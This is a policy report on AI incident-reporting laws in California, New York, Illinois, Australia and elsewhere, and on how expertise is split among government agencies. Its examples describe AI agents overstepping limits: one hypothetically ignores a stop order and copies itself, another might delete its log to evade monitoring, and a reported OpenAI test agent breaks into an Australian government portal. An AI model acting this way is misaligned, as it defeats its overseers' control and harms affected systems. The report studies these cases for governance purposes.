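California was the first state to regulate frontier developers, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature rewrote it to match California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its reporting duty also begins on 1 January 2027, so for now only California's reporting duty applies.

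All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The laws also share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. One kind is deception of the developer by its own model, described earlier in connection with near misses. The others all require harm:

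- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

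| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
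| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

California and Illinois chose emergency agencies to receive the reports, while New York chose the department that supervises banks and insurers. The information on Illinois's fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

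States require duplicate incident reports, but the duplication adds little work. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use California's list of what a report must contain almost word for word: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could write one page and send it to four offices. If it sends the page within 72 hours of first having good reason to believe that an incident occurred, it will meet every deadline except the 24-hour one for imminent danger.

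The routine documents will be a greater burden. Each state requires large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Once the three laws are fully in force, a developer could have to make 12 submissions a year, when four would be enough if the states shared them. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, New York every two years and Illinois every year, and New York will divide the running costs of its new office among them. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework both begin in 2028. A developer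 may be able to use the same framework in all three states, because the laws list the same ten topics for it.

The states may pass incident reports to federal agencies but do not have to. Each state will also publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out names to protect trade secrets and security, so a reader who adds up all three could count the same incident three times.

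California's SB 53 prevents a further layer of local rules by overriding any that the state's cities or counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. Other states may still add requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft with its own definition of a critical safety incident.

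Fines are unlikely to persuade a company to report. A large developer that hid one incident from all three states would risk about $3 million in total for first violations, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In California and New York, every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be fined, so a start-up that had trained a model above the threshold would face no fine under either AI law for failing to report.

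### One theft of model weights

Suppose a frontier developer is listed on a US stock exchange, has revenue well over $500 million and holds a defence contract. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security staff discover that hackers have copied the weights of its most capable model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping criminals. Nobody has been hurt so far.

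Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes two federal duties that already apply to companies of this kind. A listed company must file a public disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors. If it decides on a Wednesday, the filing is due the following Tuesday. A defence contractor must report an incident to the Department of War within 72 hours, though in this case the duty probably applies only if the thieves also reached systems that hold or handle defence information.

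If CISA's rule were in force as proposed, the company would also have to report to CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because losing the weights is surely a substantial loss of confidentiality. In December 2026 that report is still voluntary. If the thieves also took customers' personal data, state data-breach laws would require the company to notify those customers and often state officials.

The company would owe no report under any of the three state AI laws, even though they are the only laws in the example that deal specifically with frontier models. Theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The laws count intangible property, and the company might value the weights at more than $1 billion, but a catastrophic risk has to come from something a model does, and here a person stole the weights. The company also still has its own copy of the weights,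 and the laws don't count any fall in its share price.

Suppose two months later criminals use the stolen model, with its safeguards removed, to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The table compares the two stages, assuming all three state laws and the CISA rule as proposed are in force.

| Recipient | Theft alone | A death results |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Four business days after the company decides the theft is material | Perhaps an amended filing |
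| Department of War | 72 hours, if the thieves reached defence information | Probably nothing new |
| CISA | 72 hours | A supplement, if the company has important new facts |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | 15 days |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Nothing | 72 hours |
| Illinois' emergency agency and Attorney General | Nothing | 72 hours, to both |

The theft alone leads to two or three reports, and none goes to an authority with a legal duty to oversee frontier AI. Four state offices hear about the theft only after someone has died, and they may not hear even then, because the state deadlines run from what the developer knows. The hospital would know about the death and the attack but probably not which model the criminals had used. The developer might read about the attack in the news without connecting it to the stolen weights, in which case no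 state deadline would start.

There is a case for leaving the theft to the cyber agencies. CISA can help contain a break-in and warn other companies, which a state emergency office would struggle to do. Every extra office that holds a detailed account of the theft is also another place from which the details could leak. But MeriTalk describes new questions on CISA's form about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats. The answers would help CISA connect the theft with other attacks, but not assess how dangerous the stolen model could be in the wrong hands. California's emergency office would be better prepared to assess that danger because it already receives the company's risk summaries, yet the company does not have to tell it that the model has been stolen.

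The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, required companies to report the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's text set the very high standard for critical harm described earlier, but companies had to report even if that harm had not occurred. The amended law dropped this requirement when it adopted California's definition. Companies now have a single definition across three states, but New York no longer gets early warning of stolen models. For weights in particular, that seems a poor exchange, because a report is most useful before anyone has used the weights.

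The whistleblower chapter of California's law defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, to include theft of weights that causes loss of property, even without an injury. But that definition only helps to decide which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The definition does not require the company to report anything.

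If the company also sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice, it would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. The AI Office could then learn about the theft from the company's report before California officials did.

### Dangerous behaviour that triggers no report

Now suppose there is no thief. The developer uses an AI agent, built on the same model, to run experiments on its own servers. An engineer tells the agent to stop, but it carries on for two days, starts extra copies of itself to speed up the work, and records each step in a log that anyone on the team can read. By the time staff shut it down, it has harmed nobody and no data has left the company.

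The Department of War has no reason to expect a report, as the agent did not touch defence information. CISA's proposed rule covers events that jeopardise information or computer systems "without lawful authority". The company had given the agent access to these servers, and two days of unwanted experiments would be hard to call a substantial incident. Investors would probably not consider the episode material either.

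The developer has no incident to report to any of the three states under their AI laws, because the loss of control did not cause death or bodily injury and the agent ignored an instruction openly, without deceiving anyone. However, a model that keeps working after its makers tell it to stop is close to the danger these laws were written to address.

The states might later learn of the episode from the summaries the company sends them of its catastrophic risk assessments, but the company might not consider two days of unwanted experiments relevant to those assessments. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the states, but few outsiders would know about the episode, and it would not meet the definition. An employee in California who thought it revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk could tell the Attorney General, and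 the law would protect that employee from retaliation.

The answer could have been different if the agent had deleted its log so that staff would not notice the extra copies. It would then have used deception to get round the company's monitoring, and the company could have had to report the episode to California within 15 days, but only if it accepted that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company would not have to report the agent for hiding its work during a test designed to provoke that kind of deception.

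## What happens when an AI incident fits no existing channel?

The runaway agent in that example is imaginary, but Australia had a real case in June 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and the website, did not notice.

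The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, but the reporting history is unusually well documented.

### From the portal to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November, after a request from a senator, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from the timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds from these documents. The meeting on 1 September comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian news report that relays Guardian Australia. The date of the report to the national cyber centre comes from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Many accounts date the intrusion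 to 18 June, which is the US date; it was already the next day in Australia.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles; the intrusion does not come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
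| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email in their daily check |
| 14 September | Staff begin to validate the email's claims |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the Prime Minister's office have all heard |

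The whole process took about 92 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to write to anyone, and the government took the last nine.

### Why OpenAI did not have to tell anyone

Australia already had reporting duties for cyber incidents and data breaches, but neither applied to OpenAI. An Australian minister explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* that operators of certain critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents. Such a duty falls on the attacked organisation, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The data breach scheme covers personal information, and the agent had apparently taken none.

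The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The AI Safety Institute monitored and tested new models, but Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

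OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was theirs alone, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

California's and Europe's AI laws might not have required a report either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face break-in too minor for mandatory reporting in their state. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so it probably would not have met California's threshold either, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. The EU's rules might not have covered it because OpenAI had not released the model. But OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. The EU had an office expecting such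 reports, which may have made notification more likely even where the legal duty was doubtful.

### Where the time went

The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so no reporting deadline could have shortened it. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in.

Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have helped. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found the design of Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", as IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* reported. A new regulator that could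 inspect how developers monitor their own agents might have led to earlier discovery, but only if its inspectors had thought to ask about tests reaching government websites, which few people were worried about in June.

OpenAI spent the next 29 days on its own review. It told ITPro that it was "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations. Kwon conceded that partial information would have been better than none.

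A duty to notify would have helped here if its 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI recorded the intrusion, because notice would then have been due by 15 August. If the deadline had started only when the company finished validating the facts, the duty would have changed nothing. Parliament could have created this duty without a new body by naming the Australian Cyber Security Centre as the recipient.

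The mailbox delayed the response by a day and a half, and perhaps by the weekend as well. The public service minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI had also described the matter as a "security vulnerability", the kind of flaw that outside researchers report. That may be why staff spent Monday checking whether the flaw was real instead of treating the matter as a break-in that had already happened.

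OpenAI had better contacts, since Altman had met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier, but it had no official address for telling the government that its own AI had broken into a public system. Any existing agency could publish one and have somebody watch it around the clock.

The remaining delay was inside government. Services Australia told the cyber centre only after confirming the flaw, and the news then took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The AI Safety Institute already existed, but it heard around the same time at the earliest. A second AI body would have waited just as long unless a rule had sent it the report. It would have been enough to require agencies to tell the cyber centre about a possible intrusion the day they learn of it, and to require the centre to pass on anything involving an AI agent to the institute.

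A new regulator could most plausibly have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and better rules for developers and existing agencies could have removed most of the other 38 days. Someone would still have to penalise developers that don't report incidents, which may or may not require a new regulator.

Services Australia must notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but its record is a reason not to expect too much from such rules. Auditors found that it had sent 117 of its 165 notices since 2018–19 at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency was usually slower than OpenAI, which had no legal duty to report and no known recipient.

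The same audit found that Services Australia cannot compel other organisations to tell it when they lose Medicare numbers or similar identifiers, and recommended that the government consider fixing this. That reform would not have covered the June incident, because the agent took no identifiers.

### What Australia decided in November

In late September the government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the reviewers were to assess whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were fit to deal with a cyber incident involving AI. They were also to make recommendations on reporting thresholds and pathways, escalation inside government, AI firms' duties to notify, penalties, and the security of government networks. Services Australia, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute took part,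 so some reviewers were examining their own agencies' conduct.

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the reviewers divided the blame for the delay between OpenAI and the government.

Accepting all 18 recommendations commits the government to less than it seems to, because some only call for further thought. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), published by the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, quotes the wording of three. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory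 AI company reporting", leaving out the word "consider".

The government made a firmer commitment in a separate announcement the same day. It said it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies, including a duty to notify it rapidly of incidents, and that a new regulator would enforce them. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), from the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that there is no draft law, no start date and no threshold for deciding which companies or models the duties would cover.

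| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty on frontier AI companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly | Announced, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| A fixed deadline for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause | The government is to consider it (recommendation 3) |
| Legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses | The government is to explore options (recommendation 4) |
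| A crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own AI model | Government departments are to consider options (recommendation 8) |

A Reuters report carried by CNA said companies would report "immediately", but the government's word was "rapidly". Nobody has yet said how many hours that means.

The protection in recommendation 4 would follow Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that a firm discloses. Parliament's AI committee has since gone further. Its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), calls for clear reporting deadlines and a ban on using a compulsory report's contents to penalise the firm that made it. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law either.

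The government has not yet decided which office should receive the reports. Under the announced plan, companies would notify "the Australian Government", which OpenAI could argue it did on 10 September. Albanese has said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, will require a proper mode of notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Kwon said OpenAI should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear about an incident. If developers do that, Australia will have replaced a reporting gap with duplicate reporting, which is an improvement but could be awkward once there are deadlines and fines.

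### Borrowed channels in other countries

Many countries, like Australia, have powerful models in use but no frontier developer based there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. It reviews the original texts provision by provision, up to 30 July 2026, for what they say on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

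Sixteen of the twenty have rules or guidance on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the public bodies involved have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes, so they apply to those the older rules already covered, such as firms that use AI systems, online platforms and supervised businesses. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers by law to have their models evaluated.

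Borrowed channels can work well when a bank's chatbot goes wrong, because the bank already has a supervisor. They would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the model had no Australian customer and reached the portal from a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, so a reporting duty on every Australian business that uses AI would not have produced a report.

The survey counts a line in a strategy paper and a binding duty as one provision each, so the 22% figure is a poor guide to how well any one country is protected. The survey is more useful for finding recurring gaps. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. An earlier comparison of California's law with the EU's found the same three gaps, so the lack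 of a domestic frontier developer does not fully explain them.

The second gap matters for OpenAI's agents. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cyber incidents involving misaligned agents. Each organisation learns only about its own case, which may look trivial. Unless some public body collects the notices, only OpenAI can see how often these incidents happen and whether the problem is getting worse.

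Government testers can have incidents too. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's count of 19 events, over ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. As announced, Australia's planned reporting duty would apply to frontier AI companies, not to a public body whose test went wrong in the same way. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI rules.

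### AI failures in India's telecoms networks

India has a gap in AI incident reporting even for domestic telecoms operators, which the government already regulates. These operators use AI to manage traffic, allocate radio spectrum and block spam. Firms must report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national CERT, and a 2023 act covers personal data breaches, but India has no general AI law.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, examined these rules together with the Telecommunications Act of 2023 and concluded that the rules focus on cybersecurity and data breaches, and miss AI failures that involve neither. They give the example of an AI spam filter, like the one the operator Bharti Airtel uses, which could block genuine messages by mistake. Customers might miss a warning from their bank, but nobody would have hacked the network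 or leaked any data. A model that manages network traffic may also get gradually worse as conditions drift away from its training data, or give some groups of customers poorer service than others.

Agarwal and Nene argue that copying the EU's definition would not close this gap, because a "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure is too high a bar for a network that gradually gets worse. They propose their own definition, which also covers AI that introduces "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes" into automated processes. They would require high-risk failures to be reported in a standard format to an existing government body.

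The definition is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm for bias or unpredictable results. Read literally, it would count any strange answer from a customer service chatbot as an incident. The scope of reporting would then depend almost entirely on what "high-risk" means. The size of the gap is also unclear, since the spam filter example is hypothetical and Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that operators are reluctant to disclose such failures for commercial reasons. A small trial with a few large operators, held before the government fixes a definition in law, would show whether there is much to report.

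Their choice of an existing body is easier to accept, even though Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications and might prefer it. The operators already answer to the government, and their reporting rules mainly need a wider trigger. Widening the trigger in Australia's older reporting rules would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because those rules did not apply to OpenAI.

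## Why is expertise divided between AI institutes, cyber agencies and sector supervisors?

Indian telecoms operators answer to a department that already has power over them, but few AI incidents fall under a single authority. The bank in the EU example dealt with a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and a CSIRT, none of which tests general-purpose models. Expertise is divided partly because of how legislatures write laws, and partly because the knowledge takes years to build and governments and companies often keep it secret.

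### How legislatures create overlap

Legislatures write some laws about a harm, such as the misuse of personal data, some about an industry, such as banking, and some about a technology, such as AI. One event can fall under all three, as the attack on the bank did. New laws also rarely repeal the older ones they overlap. The EU AI Act left the GDPR and DORA in force and only excused some firms from parts of one report.

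Overlap is normal in American law too. Farhang and Yaver (2016), cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, found that the average law gives powers to almost three federal agencies and contains about two and a half clauses that give more than one body authority over the same activity.

Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, describes two choices Congress makes when it grants authority. It can choose one agency or several, and it can cover a whole subject or only part of it. Gersen uses the term "underlap" for areas where no agency has authority. Gersen adds that Congress may leave the boundaries between agencies vague on purpose, so that agencies build up expertise in the hope of gaining authority over the area.

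Agencies do not always want more jurisdiction, though. Gersen's examples include the Environmental Protection Agency, which insisted it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration, which for years denied that it could regulate tobacco. An agency that could plausibly claim jurisdiction over an AI incident may also decline it.

*Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam, 2011) examines separate US statutes that can reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. These overlaps, which in effect let the executive choose among agencies, are mostly unintentional or side effects of Congress pursuing another aim. Preventing them in advance is burdensome, so Marisam prefers to let the White House and the agencies divide up the work afterwards, and would tolerate some duplication.

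*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects several explanations. Congressional committees want a share of any new authority for the agencies they oversee, and lawmakers may also want the expertise of several agencies. Sometimes overlap is a compromise. In the paper's car emissions example, the EPA alone would set limits too strict for the House, the Senate and the President all to accept, while the road safety agency alone would protect established carmakers too much. A new agency would be expensive. If the two agencies share the job, they may settle on a policy that both chambers and the President would prefer to none.

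The division of authority may also be unplanned. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had authority over greenhouse gases, which created a possible overlap with the road safety agency's fuel economy rules decades after Congress had passed the law in question. Freeman and Rossi expect overlap to last whatever its cause, because committees, agencies and the groups that benefit from them all resist giving it up. They also expect Congress to be more willing to help fix an accidental overlap than one that serves its members.

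These theories explain the large number of federal cyber rules better than they explain the AI institutes, which the British and American governments set up by executive decision, so no committee had to win a share of them. Aagaard, a legal scholar who studied how the EPA and the workplace safety agency manage their shared jurisdiction, offers an explanation that does not depend on committees: problems that cut across legal fields invite overlapping jurisdiction. AI is such a problem, and one organization rarely has all the kinds of knowledge needed to deal with it.

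### What each kind of body knows

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to hack. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model like this endangers the country's banks.

An AI institute tests what a model can do. Its staff run the model on hacking tasks, try to get round its safeguards and compare it with other companies' models. CAISI has also tested foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4. But an institute cannot learn from these tests whether criminals are already using the model, or which banks still run the software it can break into.

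A cyber agency is better placed to identify attackers. CISA defends most civilian federal networks, coordinates security advice for 16 critical sectors, and learns about intruders from the firms they attack. It can recognise a familiar group's methods and warn the next likely victim. But cyber agencies usually cannot explain why a model refused one request and complied with a slightly different one.

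A banking supervisor can judge what a successful attack would do because it knows which banks depend on the same supplier, how long customers could manage without card payments, and which old systems a bank cannot repair quickly. To use this knowledge, it needs the AI institute to identify the danger and the cyber agency to estimate how likely an attack is. The supervisor can do little with a model's test score unless someone can connect it to software that banks use.

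These boundaries are not strict, since AI institutes employ hacking specialists and cyber agencies study AI. In some fields one body has nearly all the relevant expertise. For example, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories combine classified facilities with deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, suggests in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the laboratories could take on some of the government's testing of AI models. It attributes the current mix of US agencies working on AI security to the fact that AI's most dramatic advances have been in hacking. An equally dramatic advance in biology would probably bring in different agencies.

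### Britain's AI and cyber bodies

Britain divides the work fairly clearly between the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre (part of the intelligence agency GCHQ) and sector regulators. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) left AI rules to the sector regulators, which were to apply five common principles. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, deals with AI in consumer finance, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices.

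The institute is well funded but less well connected to the regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority can act against a bank that uses an unsafe model, but it does not test frontier models. The institute does, but only with developers' permission, so it has reason to be careful about sharing its findings. If a developer thought test results would go straight to its customers' regulators, it might agree to fewer tests.

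Developers also control who else sees their models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented because AI companies improvise them for different groups. Governments, including the American government, are now trying to take back some control. A reported American request to withhold models from British testers delayed the institute's work in September 2026, and even a generous British budget cannot make up for that kind of lost access.

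### The American order of June 2026

The United States has more bodies involved, and the division of labour changed several times in 2026. In May, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the administration was debating whether to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in assessing AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a bigger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

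Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

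In May, the President rejected a draft of the order that allowed up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Commerce houses CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of AI models, which therefore gained even this small role only late in the drafting.

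The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes how the order divides the work. The table combines that account with Horizon's.

| Body | What it knows best | Role under the order | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign hackers, codes and classified networks | Decides which models are covered; helps to lead the benchmark and the voluntary scheme | One of the government's deepest pools of cyber specialists |
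| CISA | Civilian networks and critical infrastructure | Helps to lead the benchmark and the voluntary scheme; issues security directives to federal agencies | Lost about a third of its staff in a year; on its third acting director in June |
| Treasury | The financial sector | Helps to lead the benchmark and the voluntary scheme; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | New to AI policy; made no specific request for clearinghouse money for 2027 |
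| CAISI, through NIST | Testing AI models | NIST is consulted | $10 million a year |
| Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls, mostly on chips | None | Can restrict exports by law |

At the start of the year, most people would not have expected Treasury to have a leading role. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and soon became one of the administration's most active voices on AI. The order gave Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse, which is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Treasury's knowledge of banks will help with the banks' own software, but the clearinghouse is supposed to work with operators of all critical infrastructure, which is closer to CISA's normal job. As in Marisam's account of presidents choosing among agencies, the president seems to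 have picked Treasury partly because it was the most engaged.

The NSA's role is also contested. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no public definition of a covered model. The NSA is probably the agency best able to judge how dangerous a hacking tool is, but it also carries out hacking operations itself, and outsiders cannot check whether its standard is sensible.

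### From a voluntary scheme to something like a licence

The order created no power to stop a release. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a law authorising them, and that the order relied on none. But the Commerce Department could already use export controls to much the same effect. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew the models until 1 July.

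The order does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls and normally deals with chips and the machines that make them. So CAISI had the testing agreements, the NSA had the benchmark, and the bureau, which has little history of assessing AI models, had the power to take one off the market. CAISI and the bureau also belong to the same department, which makes it harder for a developer to treat CAISI purely as an adviser.

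At the government's request, OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described these partners as "government-approved users". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish it.

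Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. Conner writes that because the framework is secret, it is unclear which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the argument at greater length and adds that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

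The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, and its argument rests mainly on two releases in one summer. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. But this does not look like an ordinary voluntary scheme, since the government forced one company to withdraw its models and then told another when it could launch. The arrangement may even offer companies fewer protections than licensing, which normally lets them read the conditions and appeal against a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review.

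### What keeps the knowledge apart

Even when an order puts agencies on the same committee, several obstacles keep them from learning what the others know. One is that the NSA's benchmark is classified, and the order allows officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate". There are good reasons for this, since a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But a California state official who receives a report about an assessed model may not be allowed to see the assessment, and the same is probably true of many staff at banking supervisors.

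Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Developers that show officials an unreleased model do not want rivals to learn how it works, so the order promises confidentiality, limits on use and protection of intellectual property. Every extra agency that sees the material makes a leak more likely. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers. But RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical work.

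Agencies also struggle to hire, because AI companies can usually pay far more than governments and few people understand both AI and a field such as hacking or bank supervision. Horizon calls the shortage urgent. It has an interest in saying so because it runs a fellowship to fill such jobs, but CISA's losses and CAISI's small budget also suggest a shortage. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which the order involves at nearly every step, has only a few dozen staff, and some of those working on AI left in the spring. The order expands a federal hiring programme for cyber specialists, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for a reserve of outside AI experts. But the government gains little expertise overall if agencies mostly recruit from one another. The reported move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House, for example, would give the President's staff more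 expertise but leave CAISI with less for testing.

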